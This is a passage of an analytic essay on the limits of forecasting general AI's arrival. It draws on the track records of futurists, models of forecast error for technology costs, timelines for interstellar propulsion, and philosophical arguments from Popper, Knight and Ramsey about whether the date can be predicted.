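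Without a baseline, it is also hard to tell whether the forecasters were skilled or the questions were easy. One of the 81 military forecasts was that a drone would carry a laser for marking targets, which the US Army had already tried in the 1980s with a drone called Aquila. Other forecasts on the list contradict each other. One source expected a high-power laser on combat aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. Combining such forecasts can make well-informed and poorly informed authors look more alike than they were. Kott and Perconti also warn that their score leaves out technologies that appeared but that no one on their list had predicted.

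Muehlhauser complains that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few forecasts that came true, while sceptics list a few that were badly wrong. Even an honest collector may start from a biased sample, because a striking success can be quoted for decades while most failures are forgotten. In 2014, for instance, newspapers praised the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov for the accuracy of his 1964 predictions about life fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti knew of no one who had scored those predictions systematically.

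In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by looking for thoughtful people who had predicted something like advances in AI but hadn't become famous for being right. He chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score their non-fiction predictions. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, summed up the results as not great but not terrible. Luu scored a different group of futurists and was much harsher. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. The two exercises had different scorers and subjects, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say how well a typical futurist does.

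Muehlhauser also commissioned a study in which Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 long-range forecasts. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

### Forecasts with probabilities attached

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself and asking for probabilities. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports that the specialists' forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

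Tetlock's earlier work found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance after about five years, although Muehlhauser thought the fall was smaller than people often suppose. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his colleagues say that the long-range results undercut the common claims that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists and that accuracy falls as forecasts extend further ahead.

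This is good evidence that some knowledge of the distant future is possible. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that rarely change. If one country in fifty acquires nuclear weapons over 25 years, a forecaster who always says "no" will be right 98% of the time. Generalists could also have always said "no", so the specialists' advantage was real. But it lay in recognising which countries were more likely to change, whereas forecasting AGI means dating a change that has never happened anywhere.

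### Testing trend lines

Researchers can also test forecasting by applying a formula to old data. They take the trend in the data up to 1980, say, extend it, and compare the result with what happened. This method needs no panel of judges and can produce thousands of forecasts.

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for forecasting the costs of 62 technologies. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year, while under Wright's law it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts and Moore's law was close behind, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon, with the square root of the logarithmic error typically rising by 2.5% a year.

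The two laws perform similarly because production usually grows at a steady rate. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then the cost falls by 20% every three years, as under Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overestimated progress, the other usually did too. If growth in production suddenly stopped, as it could if spending on AI chips stalled, Wright's law would predict that progress slows sharply, while Moore's law would predict that it continues.

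Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors in such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effects of these shocks last, so after an unusually large drop, the cost continues from its lower level instead of returning to the old trend line.

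To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it. If K is the typical size of a shock, the variance of the forecast error is:

**variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

The first term, τ, comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. The typical error is the square root of the variance. When the horizon is much shorter than the period of past data, the error grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, so looking four times as far ahead doubles it. When the horizon is much longer than that period, the error grows in proportion to the horizon. The formula leaves out a small correction for error in the estimate of K.

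Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, using 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, probably because years of unusually fast or slow progress tend to come in runs. When they allowed for this, the model fitted the errors well.

### Computer memory at 10 and 30 years

One hardware example is DRAM, the main type of memory chip in computers. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the logarithm of its cost fell by 0.45 a year, so the cost fell by about 36% a year. In the formula, K is 0.38, and m is 36 because 37 years of data give 36 yearly changes.

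At 10 years the variance is 0.38² × (10 + 100/36), or about 1.8, which gives a typical error of 1.4. At 30 years it is 0.38² × (30 + 900/36), or about 7.9, which gives a typical error of 2.8. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises these errors to about 1.8 and 3.8, the values used in the table. The errors are in the logarithm of cost, so the actual cost at 30 years could easily differ from the forecast by a factor of nearly 50.

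| Horizon | Central forecast | 80% interval for the fall in cost | When cost reaches the central forecast, 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90 times cheaper | 8 to 980 times | 6 to 18 years |
| 30 years | 730,000 times cheaper | 4,800 to 110 million times | 21 to 45 years |

The price forecast for 30 years ahead is almost useless for planning a budget, because the top of its range is over 20,000 times the bottom. By the error rule, the date when memory reaches a given price is much less uncertain. But even with nearly four decades of unusually good data, a forecaster who knew exactly how cheap memory had to become would have an 80% interval of 24 years for the date.

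Uncertainty about how much computing power is required would widen the interval further. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude. At DRAM's rate of improvement, that adds a spread of about 20 years, even if the trend is perfectly smooth.

Fast growth reduces uncertainty about a forecast date less when the uncertainty comes from a noisy trend than when it comes from a mistaken estimate of the requirement. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to have larger shocks. On their fitted line, a technology whose logarithmic cost falls by 0.05 a year has shocks of about 0.06, while one that improves nine times as fast has shocks of about 0.36. Dividing by the yearly improvement converts these shocks to about 1.2 and 0.8 years of progress, so the faster technology's date is only about a third less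 uncertain.

The 30-year interval is probably also too narrow. The main tests stopped at 20 years, and beyond 11 years actual progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast. Farmer and Lafond also started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement over the full period. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a forecaster in the past couldn't have known which trends would last.

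Nuclear electricity was one of the 13. Its US cost roughly doubled or tripled over the period they plotted, while experts' cost forecasts stayed too low by a factor of about three for several decades. According to Berkeley Lab's *energy forecasting* page, many major studies since the 1950s overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000, because forecasters didn't allow enough for surprises.

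### A good date for computer chess

Kurzweil's forecast about computer chess is one of the best examples of a forecast that got the date nearly right. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he extrapolated from the improvement in chess programs and predicted that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Chess players have numerical ratings based on their game results, and programs can earn them the same way. A forecaster in 1990 could therefore see how strong the best programs were, how fast they were improving and how far they had to go. If the best program was 300 points behind the champion and gaining 40 points a year, it would catch up in seven and a half years. If the champion turned out to be 50 points stronger than expected, catching up would take only 15 months longer.

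In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost four decades. They knew what the machine had to do, but the champion's rating alone would not have been enough to forecast the date, because chess programs were so new that there was hardly any trend to extend.

A forecast based on both a trend and a threshold can still get the date wrong. Programs for the board game Go had ratings, and the strength of the best human players was well known. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs, guessed that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2016, using deep neural networks that the older programs lacked.

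These examples are few, and people remember them for how they turned out, but larger samples support the same conclusion. Forecasts about computing were the most accurate in Albright's study and more accurate than those for most technologies in the study by Fye and colleagues, who also found that quantitative methods predicted dates most accurately. The hardware forecasts of Moravec and Bostrom, which extended a measured trend to a stated speed, also fit this pattern. Human hibernation, which had neither a measured trend nor a known threshold, is still far from being achieved.

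The chess forecast worked because it extended a measured trend to a known threshold, but forecasts of general AI have measured trends and no known threshold. In a 2013 essay, *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or that it would take more than a century. The measurements have improved enormously since then, and they make it even harder to defend confidence that AI will take more than a century. They still can't justify a precise date, just as a chess forecaster who tracked the programs carefully couldn't have named the year of the match without knowing the champion's rating.

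## What do forecasts of interstellar propulsion show?

Forecasts of interstellar travel have a physical threshold that forecasts of general AI lack. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is 4.3 light-years away. To reach it in about 70 years, a probe must travel at 6% of the speed of light, and forecasters can calculate the minimum energy needed. They also have long records of energy use and vehicle speeds to extrapolate. Yet their predicted dates for departure or arrival range from about 2040 to after 3100.

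### Extending the world's energy supply

In *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions*, Millis (2010) asked when humanity would have enough energy to spare for a starship. World energy production grew by an average of 1.89% a year between 1980 and 2007. To estimate the share available for spaceflight, he divided the energy used for Space Shuttle launches each year by total US energy use. The share peaked at 1.3 millionths in 1985. He assumed that the whole world would one day devote that share of a year's energy to an interstellar mission.

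His easiest mission is a 25,000-tonne colony ship for 500 people, which only has to leave the solar system. At 42 km/s, the speed needed to escape the Sun's gravity from the Earth's distance, the ship has 2.3 × 10^16 joules of kinetic energy. A year has 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the world would have to produce:

2.3 × 10^16 / (3.2 × 10^7 × 1.3 × 10^-6) = 5.5 × 10^14 watts

It produced 1.6 × 10^13 watts in 2007, so production has to grow 34.4-fold. The waiting-time formula then gives the date:

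**2007 + log(34.4) / log(1.0189) = 2196**

His other mission is a ten-tonne probe that stops at Alpha Centauri and sends back its findings within 75 years of launch. It has far less mass than the colony ship but travels over 400 times as fast, and kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Millis calculated dates for a perfect engine, which turns all its energy into the vehicle's motion, and for an advanced rocket whose exhaust leaves at 3% of the speed of light:

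| Mission | Energy grows 3.62% a year | 1.89% | 0.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colony ship, perfect engine | 2106 | 2196 | 4220 |
| Colony ship, rocket | 2257 | 2482 | 7571 |
| Probe, perfect engine | 2247 | 2463 | 7343 |
| Probe, rocket | 2301 | 2566 | 8551 |

The outer columns add or subtract 1.73 percentage points, the standard deviation of annual growth. This exaggerates the statistical uncertainty, because good and bad years would partly cancel out. The 4220 date requires energy growth to average 0.16% a year for 22 centuries, as if every year were fairly bad. Farmer and Lafond's formula for trends with random shocks gives a typical error of about 36 years for the colony ship's date, or a range of roughly 2160 to 2230.

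That narrower range assumes that average growth stays the same for two centuries, which 27 years of data cannot establish. Energy use cannot keep growing even at 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, according to Do the Math (2011), a physics blog at the University of California San Diego. At that rate, energy use would grow from the blog's starting point of 12 terawatts to exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over 400 years. The rocket probe forecast for 2566 would require the world to produce about three times as much energy as that sunlight supplies. Millis (2011) wrote in *Musings on Impartiality* that his result had surprised him and had "huge uncertainty bands". That description seems fair, though the year-to-year variation in his data isn't the main source of the uncertainty.

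### The requirement depends on the mission

Physics determines a ship's kinetic energy at a given speed, but the forecaster still has to choose the ship, the speed and the engine. The rocket-powered colony ship leaves in 2482, 286 years later than the one with a perfect engine, because its exhaust is over 200 times as fast as the ship and so takes nearly all the energy. With an exhaust speed of 30 km/s, which ion engines on existing probes can reach, the same equation gives only about 1.6 times the perfect engine's energy. The ship would need about three times its own weight in propellant, but it could leave around 2220.

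The 42 km/s figure also does not include the Earth's motion around the Sun at 30 km/s. A ship launched in the direction of that motion needs less than 17 km/s to escape both the Earth and the Sun. That cuts the energy to about a sixth and makes the perfect-engine date a century earlier, about 2097.

The share of energy matters even more. The forecast assumes that people will devote as small a share of their energy to starships as Americans devoted to the Shuttle, and this assumption accounts for most of the wait. If the world gave the rocket probe 1% of its energy, much as Cotra allowed 1% of GDP for an AI training run, the date would move from 2566 to 2088.

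Millis found support in two earlier studies that also put interstellar missions two centuries away. Brice Cassenti extended the trend in vehicle speeds in 1982, and the physicist Freeman Dyson based his estimate on economic growth in 1968. According to a reader's comment under Centauri Dreams' *Beginnings of the Interstellar Idea* (2012), Dyson assumed 4% growth a year and funding on the scale of the Apollo programme.

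The three forecasts agree less than they appear to. A forecast of two centuries gives 2168 if made in 1968 and 2210 if made in 2010, so the expected date moved 42 years later in 42 years. The forecasts also cover different missions. In the energy forecast, the two-century date applies only to a colony ship with a perfect engine and no destination, and the probe to Alpha Centauri leaves nearly three centuries after that ship.

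### When should a ship leave?

Travellers who leave too early may find that a faster ship has overtaken them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when they should go. Suppose that a trip would take T years at today's speeds and that speed grows by a fraction r each year. After a wait of t years, the total time until arrival is:

**t + T / (1 + r)^t**

Waiting another year is worthwhile only if it shortens the trip by more than a year. The best time to leave is when the trip would take 1 / ln(1 + r) years. The same formula gives the best length for an AI training run.

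His example was Barnard's Star, six light-years away. In Centauri Dreams' account of the calculation, the starting speed is 150 km/s, about ten times that of the New Horizons probe at Pluto, and speed doubles every century. The trip would take 12,000 years at first, and the best time to leave is once the travel time has fallen to 144 years, which takes 6.4 doublings, or about 640 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes the paper's own figures, a wait of about 635 years and a trip of 145, or 780 in all. Missing the best time to leave makes little difference to the arrival date, since a ship that leaves after 690 years, when the trip takes a century, arrives only ten years later.

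The paper gives the growth rate as 1.4% a year. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, treats this as growth in speed and reports a total of 712 years. But if speed grew 1.4% a year, it would double every 50 years and the best trip would last 72 years. A 145-year trip requires speed to grow about half as fast. In a later paper, Kennedy (2013) applied the 1.4% to power and let speed grow as the square root of power, or 0.7% a year.

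The later paper puts the earliest arrival 1,111 years away, 331 years later than the first paper's estimate. If speed doubles every century, starting ten times slower adds 332 years, so the later paper apparently replaced the starting speed of 150 km/s with that of an existing probe. It also found that raising the growth rate from 1.4% to 2% would cut the wait before departure from 967 years to 716.

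### Which speed records?

Heller instead measured the growth in speed from historical records. Richard Trevithick's steam locomotive of 1804 moved at about one metre a second, and in 2015 Voyager 1 was leaving the solar system at about 17,000 metres a second. Speed doubled 14 times in those 211 years, which is growth of 4.72% a year.

One per cent of the speed of light is about 176 times Voyager 1's speed. Dividing the logarithm of 176 by that of 1.0472 gives 112 years, while 1.4% growth gives 372. The rate of 4.72% depends entirely on the first and last points, so small choices about the last one also move the date a long way:

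| How speed grows | Yearly growth | Years needed | 1% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1804 to Voyager 1 in 2015 (Heller) | 4.7% | 112 | 2127 |
| Same, but with Voyager 1 dated by its 1977 launch | 5.8% | 92 | 2069 |
| Same, with Voyager 1 still the fastest in 2026 | 4.5% | 118 | 2144 |
| 1804 to Parker Solar Probe in 2024 | 5.7% | 50 | 2074 |
| Voyager 1's speed in 2015, growing 1.4% a year | 1.4% | 372 | 2387 |
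| Voyager 1's speed in 2015, doubling every century | 0.7% | about 745 | about 2760 |

The second and third rows use the same spacecraft at the same speed, but their dates are 75 years apart. Voyager 1 launched in 1977, and no probe has left the solar system faster. Each year without a new record lowers the average growth rate and delays the forecast date by about a year and a half.

The Parker Solar Probe reached 191 km/s in late 2024, but only because it was falling towards the Sun. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Flight* (2025) points out that this isn't comparable with a cruising speed. Including it anyway would make the date 70 years earlier than in the third row. Forecasters therefore have to decide which kind of speed counts before fitting a curve.

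Speed records would grow unevenly even if they were chosen perfectly. Aircraft went from 11 km/h in 1903 to about 1,000 km/h in the early 1940s, or around 12% a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have expected speeds to reach 1% of light speed around 2020. Rockets continued at about the same pace until Voyager 1, and outbound speeds have not risen since. The average growth rate of 4.72% a year matches neither the fast period nor the standstill, and a forecaster can't use it to predict when another kind of engine will start the next fast period.

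Kennedy anticipated this objection. He argued that overall growth combines progress in many fields, so its rate already includes breakthroughs and a single discovery is unlikely to change it much. He also thought growth was resilient to economic collapse, disease and natural disaster. His argument is reasonable for a whole economy, where many small advances average out, but it fits the record speed of spacecraft badly, because that record depends on one or two missions and on whether anyone pays for another.

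### A probe that weighs a few grams

Breakthrough Starshot tried to cause such a jump. In 2016 the investor Yuri Milner pledged $100 million towards a proof of concept, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The project planned to launch tiny probes with reflective sails around 2040. Lasers on the ground would push them to 20% of the speed of light, and they would reach Alpha Centauri in about 20 years. On Heller's curve, vehicles reach that speed in 2191, so success would have put Starshot about 150 years ahead of the trend.

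A ten-gram probe needs surprisingly little energy to reach 20% of light speed. Its kinetic energy would be 1.9 × 10^13 joules, about as much as one and a half Shuttle launches used. By Millis's formula, the world already produced enough energy for this in 2007, even if 95% of it were wasted. His rocket probe needs about a million times as much because it has a mass of ten tonnes, carries its own propellant and stops at its destination. He had ruled out a flyby because even at 6% of light speed a probe would spend less than five hours close to its target, and Starshot's probe would spend less than an hour and a half.

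The hard parts are delivering the energy so quickly and making a sail that survives it. Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) describes an array of 100 million small lasers that together produce about 100 gigawatts. That is over four times the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest power station. The array would also have to correct for air turbulence over an area too large for the standard method.

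The project has since stopped. Citing an investigation by Scientific American, heise online's *Starshot* reports that the project's director described it as paused, that staff were trying to move parts of it elsewhere and that Milner had provided nowhere near $100 million. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, argues that it has neither failed nor been cancelled. He says the first phase was meant to find out whether any problem ruled the idea out and whether credible solutions existed, and that it did so before the pause in 2024. Both accounts can be right, because a study can find no fatal obstacle even if nobody is then willing to build the machine.

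Work on sails continues on a much smaller scale. Williams (2026) reports in *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* that engineering students at Cornell University have flown small free-flying sails in orbit. He considers laser-driven sails the only promising way to reach the nearest stars within a lifetime, but says the lasers and materials still need major advances. The 2040 launch date was a target that depended on funding, and it now looks very unlikely.

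### Proof that something is possible

Some early thinking about spaceflight has held up extremely well. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an argument that rockets could reach space, based on this equation:

**gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel)**

Reaching orbit takes a velocity change of about 9.5 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, typical of simple solid fuels, the fuelled rocket must weigh about 115 times as much as the empty one. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and oxygen, whose exhaust reaches about 4.5 km/s in modern engines. This lowers the ratio to about eight, which is difficult to build but not absurd, and dividing the rocket into stages makes it easier.

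The equation showed that spaceflight was possible and roughly what it would require, but not when it would happen. It took another 54 years and a contest between two superpowers to put a satellite in orbit. The solar sail took longer. According to *Interstellar Travel IV* (Williams, 2026), James Clerk Maxwell supplied the physics in the 1860s and Tsiolkovsky proposed a sail in 1921. Japan's IKAROS first flew one between planets in 2010, 89 years after the proposal. Dyson's 1968 starships, to be propelled by hydrogen bombs, also relied on known physics, but 58 years later nobody has begun to build one.

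The human brain is even stronger proof that general AI is possible, because it already works, but it helps engineers less than Tsiolkovsky's equation did. They could use the equation to calculate how much fuel a given rocket needs, but they can't tell from the brain how much computing power a machine needs or what program it should run.

### Does AI have the same problem?

The energy and AI forecasts differ most in their growth rates. By the error rule, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about 123 years if supply grows 1.89% a year, as in the energy forecast, but by only about one year if supply grows 10.7-fold a year, Alexander's estimate for effective compute. Cotra's lowest and highest anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart. Growth would cover that gap in less than 13 years at Alexander's rate and in about 1,600 years at the growth rate of world energy.

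AI forecasters also have a better trend to extend, because effective compute combines many separate advances and developers release new models every few months. Kennedy's argument that breakthroughs average out therefore applies much better to AI than to spaceflight. Propulsion forecasts differ by centuries mostly for reasons that don't apply to AI, so they aren't a good reason to expect AI forecasts to differ as much.

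Propulsion forecasters disagree about which mission to fly, but once they choose one, they can calculate the minimum energy it needs to within a small factor. Nobody can calculate the minimum compute for general AI that closely. If general AI needs a new idea, more compute won't produce one, just as more energy alone wouldn't have produced a laser sail.

A new idea can also make the requirement much smaller. Starshot's designers cut the energy needed to reach Alpha Centauri about a millionfold by carrying no propellant, shrinking the probe and not stopping at the destination, though the resulting mission is far less capable. An equally large cut in the compute AI needs could make today's computers sufficient, as McCarthy suspected the computers of 1976 already were, and every forecast based on compute would then be too late. The history of propulsion is therefore a reason to allow for both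 earlier and later dates.

Both fields also depend on continued funding. The Shuttle programme, which supplied the share used in the energy forecast, last flew in 2011 and now uses no energy. Starshot relied mainly on one donor. AI developers have customers and many investors, so their funding is less fragile, but they need far more of it.

A stall in spending would not by itself make AI's arrival as hard to date as interstellar travel. In the earlier stall scenarios where AI doesn't speed up research, a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement would shift the forecast arrival date by between one and a half and three years. But if hardware and methods also stopped improving, and compute grew only with an economy expanding at 3% a year, the same error would shift the date by 78 years.

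## Is the arrival date unknowable in principle or in practice?

Millis and Kennedy thought a date for interstellar travel was worth calculating. Other writers reject such forecasts for general AI, arguing that nobody can know when it will arrive and that better data wouldn't help much. Some of their arguments are about logic and would apply to any discovery, while others are about how little anyone knows so far.

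### Can anyone predict what hasn't been discovered?

The philosopher Karl Popper made the most ambitious argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was attacking theories, above all Marxism, that claim to find laws of history and use them to foretell the future. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps. The first three are the ones that matter for AI:

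1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would cause mass starvation. Malthus couldn't have known what farmers would later learn about producing food. The argument also seems ideally suited to general AI, because somebody has to discover how to build it.

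Popper's support for the second step was that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. If someone in 1957 had understood how the internet would work, that would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, according to the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*

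Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet. A professor who told a class that they can't answer questions they don't know the answers to would be right, but he wouldn't have shown that the exam contains any such questions. The column accepts that people will make discoveries nobody foresaw, but that is a sensible guess from experience, whereas Popper claimed to have proved it by logic.

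The more useful reply for AI is that people can sometimes predict when a discovery will be made without knowing its content. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine to find the secret key to a message encrypted with DES, then the standard American cipher. There were 2^56 possible keys, or about 7.2 × 10^16, and the machine tried about 90 billion a second. It found the key in 56 hours. Before the search began, the machine's designers didn't know the key, but they knew that finding it would take at most just over nine days, with a median of about four and a half.

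Popper's argument rules out predicting what a discovery will be, but not when it will come. Gordon Moore similarly predicted denser chips in 1975 without knowing the designs that would make them possible. The codebreakers could date their discovery because they knew how many keys there were and how fast the machine tried them. AI researchers can't do the same calculation because they know only roughly how fast they are trying approaches and don't know how many there are to try.

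Popper also limited his conclusion, accepting predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The Mises Institute contrasts these with the flat statement "A will happen", which he condemned. Hardware forecasts are conditional because they assume a growth rate and an amount of computing that general AI requires. Popper's objection applies only when a forecaster states the year without those conditions.

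Predictions can also change what they predict. McDonough points out that Marx weakened his own forecast by publishing it, because capitalists could read about the faults of capitalism and repair them. An AI timeline could bring the date forward by attracting investors, or delay it by persuading governments to slow development. This makes the date harder to predict, but for political rather than logical reasons.

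Popper also treated the growth of knowledge as if it came from outside history. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse objected to this in *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (1959), his review of Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, arguing that historical conditions also shape knowledge. If money, machines and the number of researchers help determine how fast people discover things, then measuring them gives a forecaster some basis for prediction.

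### How many ideas are missing?

The physicist David Deutsch extended Popper's argument to technology. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he points out that people in 1900 had never thought of nuclear power, so they couldn't have given odds on it. General AI is different because people have been thinking about it for decades. They may have overlooked an obstacle or a shortcut, but a careful forecaster can allow for that by keeping some probability on dates that her model excludes.

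Deutsch believes that general AI requires a breakthrough in philosophy. In a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he allowed that a single idea might be all that is missing, so the breakthrough could come as early as next year.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more practical version of the argument. It says that AGI's arrival date depends on how long it takes to solve a list of research problems, and that progress in basic science is hard to predict. One of the problems is hierarchical planning, the ability to break a task into smaller tasks. For example, making a sandwich includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of these problems, which is hard to reconcile with models completing software tasks that take many hours.

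Even if each discovery is unpredictable, the total wait may be less so. Suppose that each missing idea takes ten years to find on average, and is equally likely to turn up at any moment however long people have been looking. The wait then depends on how the ideas fit together:

| What is missing | Average wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 10 years | 1 to 23 years |
| Five ideas, found one after another | 50 years | 24 to 80 years |
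| Any one of five alternative ideas | 2 years | 2.5 months to 4.6 years |

If one idea is missing, the top of the interval is 22 times the bottom. If five must be found one after another, the ratio falls to a little over three, because short and long waits partly cancel out. More missing ideas therefore make the date later, but they also make the wait easier to predict relative to its length.

The bottom row matters because there is often more than one way to reach a goal. Gwern, who writes about AI and statistics, gives the example of flight, which people have achieved with balloons, propellers, jets and rockets. A critic of the Montgolfier brothers, who built the first balloons to carry people, could have correctly said that their method would never lead to flying like a bird, but would have been wrong to conclude that human flight was centuries away.

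Nobody knows how many ideas general AI still needs, how long each will take, or whether they are steps on one path or alternatives. Even if we knew that five ideas were missing, the wait could be two years or fifty. This gap in our knowledge is serious, but research could narrow it, which would be impossible if the arrival date were unknowable in principle.

### Uncertainty without odds

Even if it is logically possible to predict the date, there may be no way to calculate its probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". People can calculate a probability from known proportions, as with dice, or from how often something has happened in a large group of similar cases, as with fires in insured houses. Some events are too unlike any others to belong to such a group, and Knight argued that people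 have only opinions about them and that no measurable probability exists.

John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He said that, in his sense of the word, roulette was not uncertain and the weather was only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about such matters and that there was no scientific basis for calculating their probability.

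Keynes's example of an invention becoming obsolete is close to a question about technology timelines, because an invention becomes obsolete when something better replaces it. But the limits of what can be forecast can change. Farmer and Lafond's error ranges for technology costs depend on data that nobody had in 1937, when Keynes wrote his list.

The standard reply to Knight comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In a 1926 paper, he proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti later developed the same idea. Suppose someone sells two tickets. One costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2040, and the other costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it doesn't. A customer who buys both spends 90 cents and is certain to collect a dollar. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the seller has to make the two prices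 add up to a dollar. Similar reasoning gives the other rules of probability, and none of this requires a group of similar cases.

People do offer such bets. A commenter under *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* was willing to stake up to $10,000 against short timelines.

Forecasters who don't gamble can use a scoring rule. Under the Brier score, invented for weather forecasts in 1950, a forecaster who reports a probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If her real belief is p, the penalty she expects is:

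**p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The Brier score penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the probability she states and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. She minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she actually believes. If she thinks AGI is 20% likely by 2040, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% to sound sensible, and 0.25 for saying 50% on the grounds that nobody can know.

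Betting and scoring show that people can attach a number to any question that someone will eventually be able to settle, but not that the number is any good. One participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published discussion, admits that their median date for superintelligence can be decades away or less than ten years away, depending on whom they have talked to most recently. Ramsey could turn either answer into betting odds, but Knight would say that neither measures anything.

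A follower of Knight can also decline to name a single price. He might buy the AGI ticket for no more than 15 cents and sell it for no less than 70 cents. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why this can seem reasonable. In his example, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn can explain this preference, because if they think red is less than 50% likely there, they should think black is more than 50% likely and prefer that urn when betting on black.

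Whether that preference is a mistake is still disputed. If it isn't, an honest estimate of the probability of AGI by 2040 may be a range, such as 15% to 70%. That range is vague, but it is still incompatible with being sure that AGI will arrive by then or that it won't.

### Inventors who didn't see it coming

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from history that the date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, because they will make it. Even they tend to think it is decades away until they see how to do it, so everyone else, who knows less, has almost no chance of seeing it coming. He concluded that people can rarely make confident predictions about timing more than a year or two ahead.

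Yudkowsky's examples come from aviation and nuclear physics. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky's explanation is that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

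Yudkowsky also mentions the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 called the hope of getting useful energy from atoms "moonshine". Rutherford split atoms by laboriously bombarding them. Yudkowsky suspects that Rutherford judged the future by how hard this was with the tools of the day, and thinks that many AI researchers do the same.

Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, agreed with much of this but found the examples weaker than they look. The only source for Wright's prediction is a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous for proving it wrong. He may have misremembered a moment of frustration or embellished the story. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", but when someone asked what he meant, he said ten per cent, and things that are 10% likely do happen. Rutherford's dismissal helped to bring about the discovery, because it annoyed the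 physicist Leo Szilard so much that he set out to disprove it and soon thought of the chain reaction.

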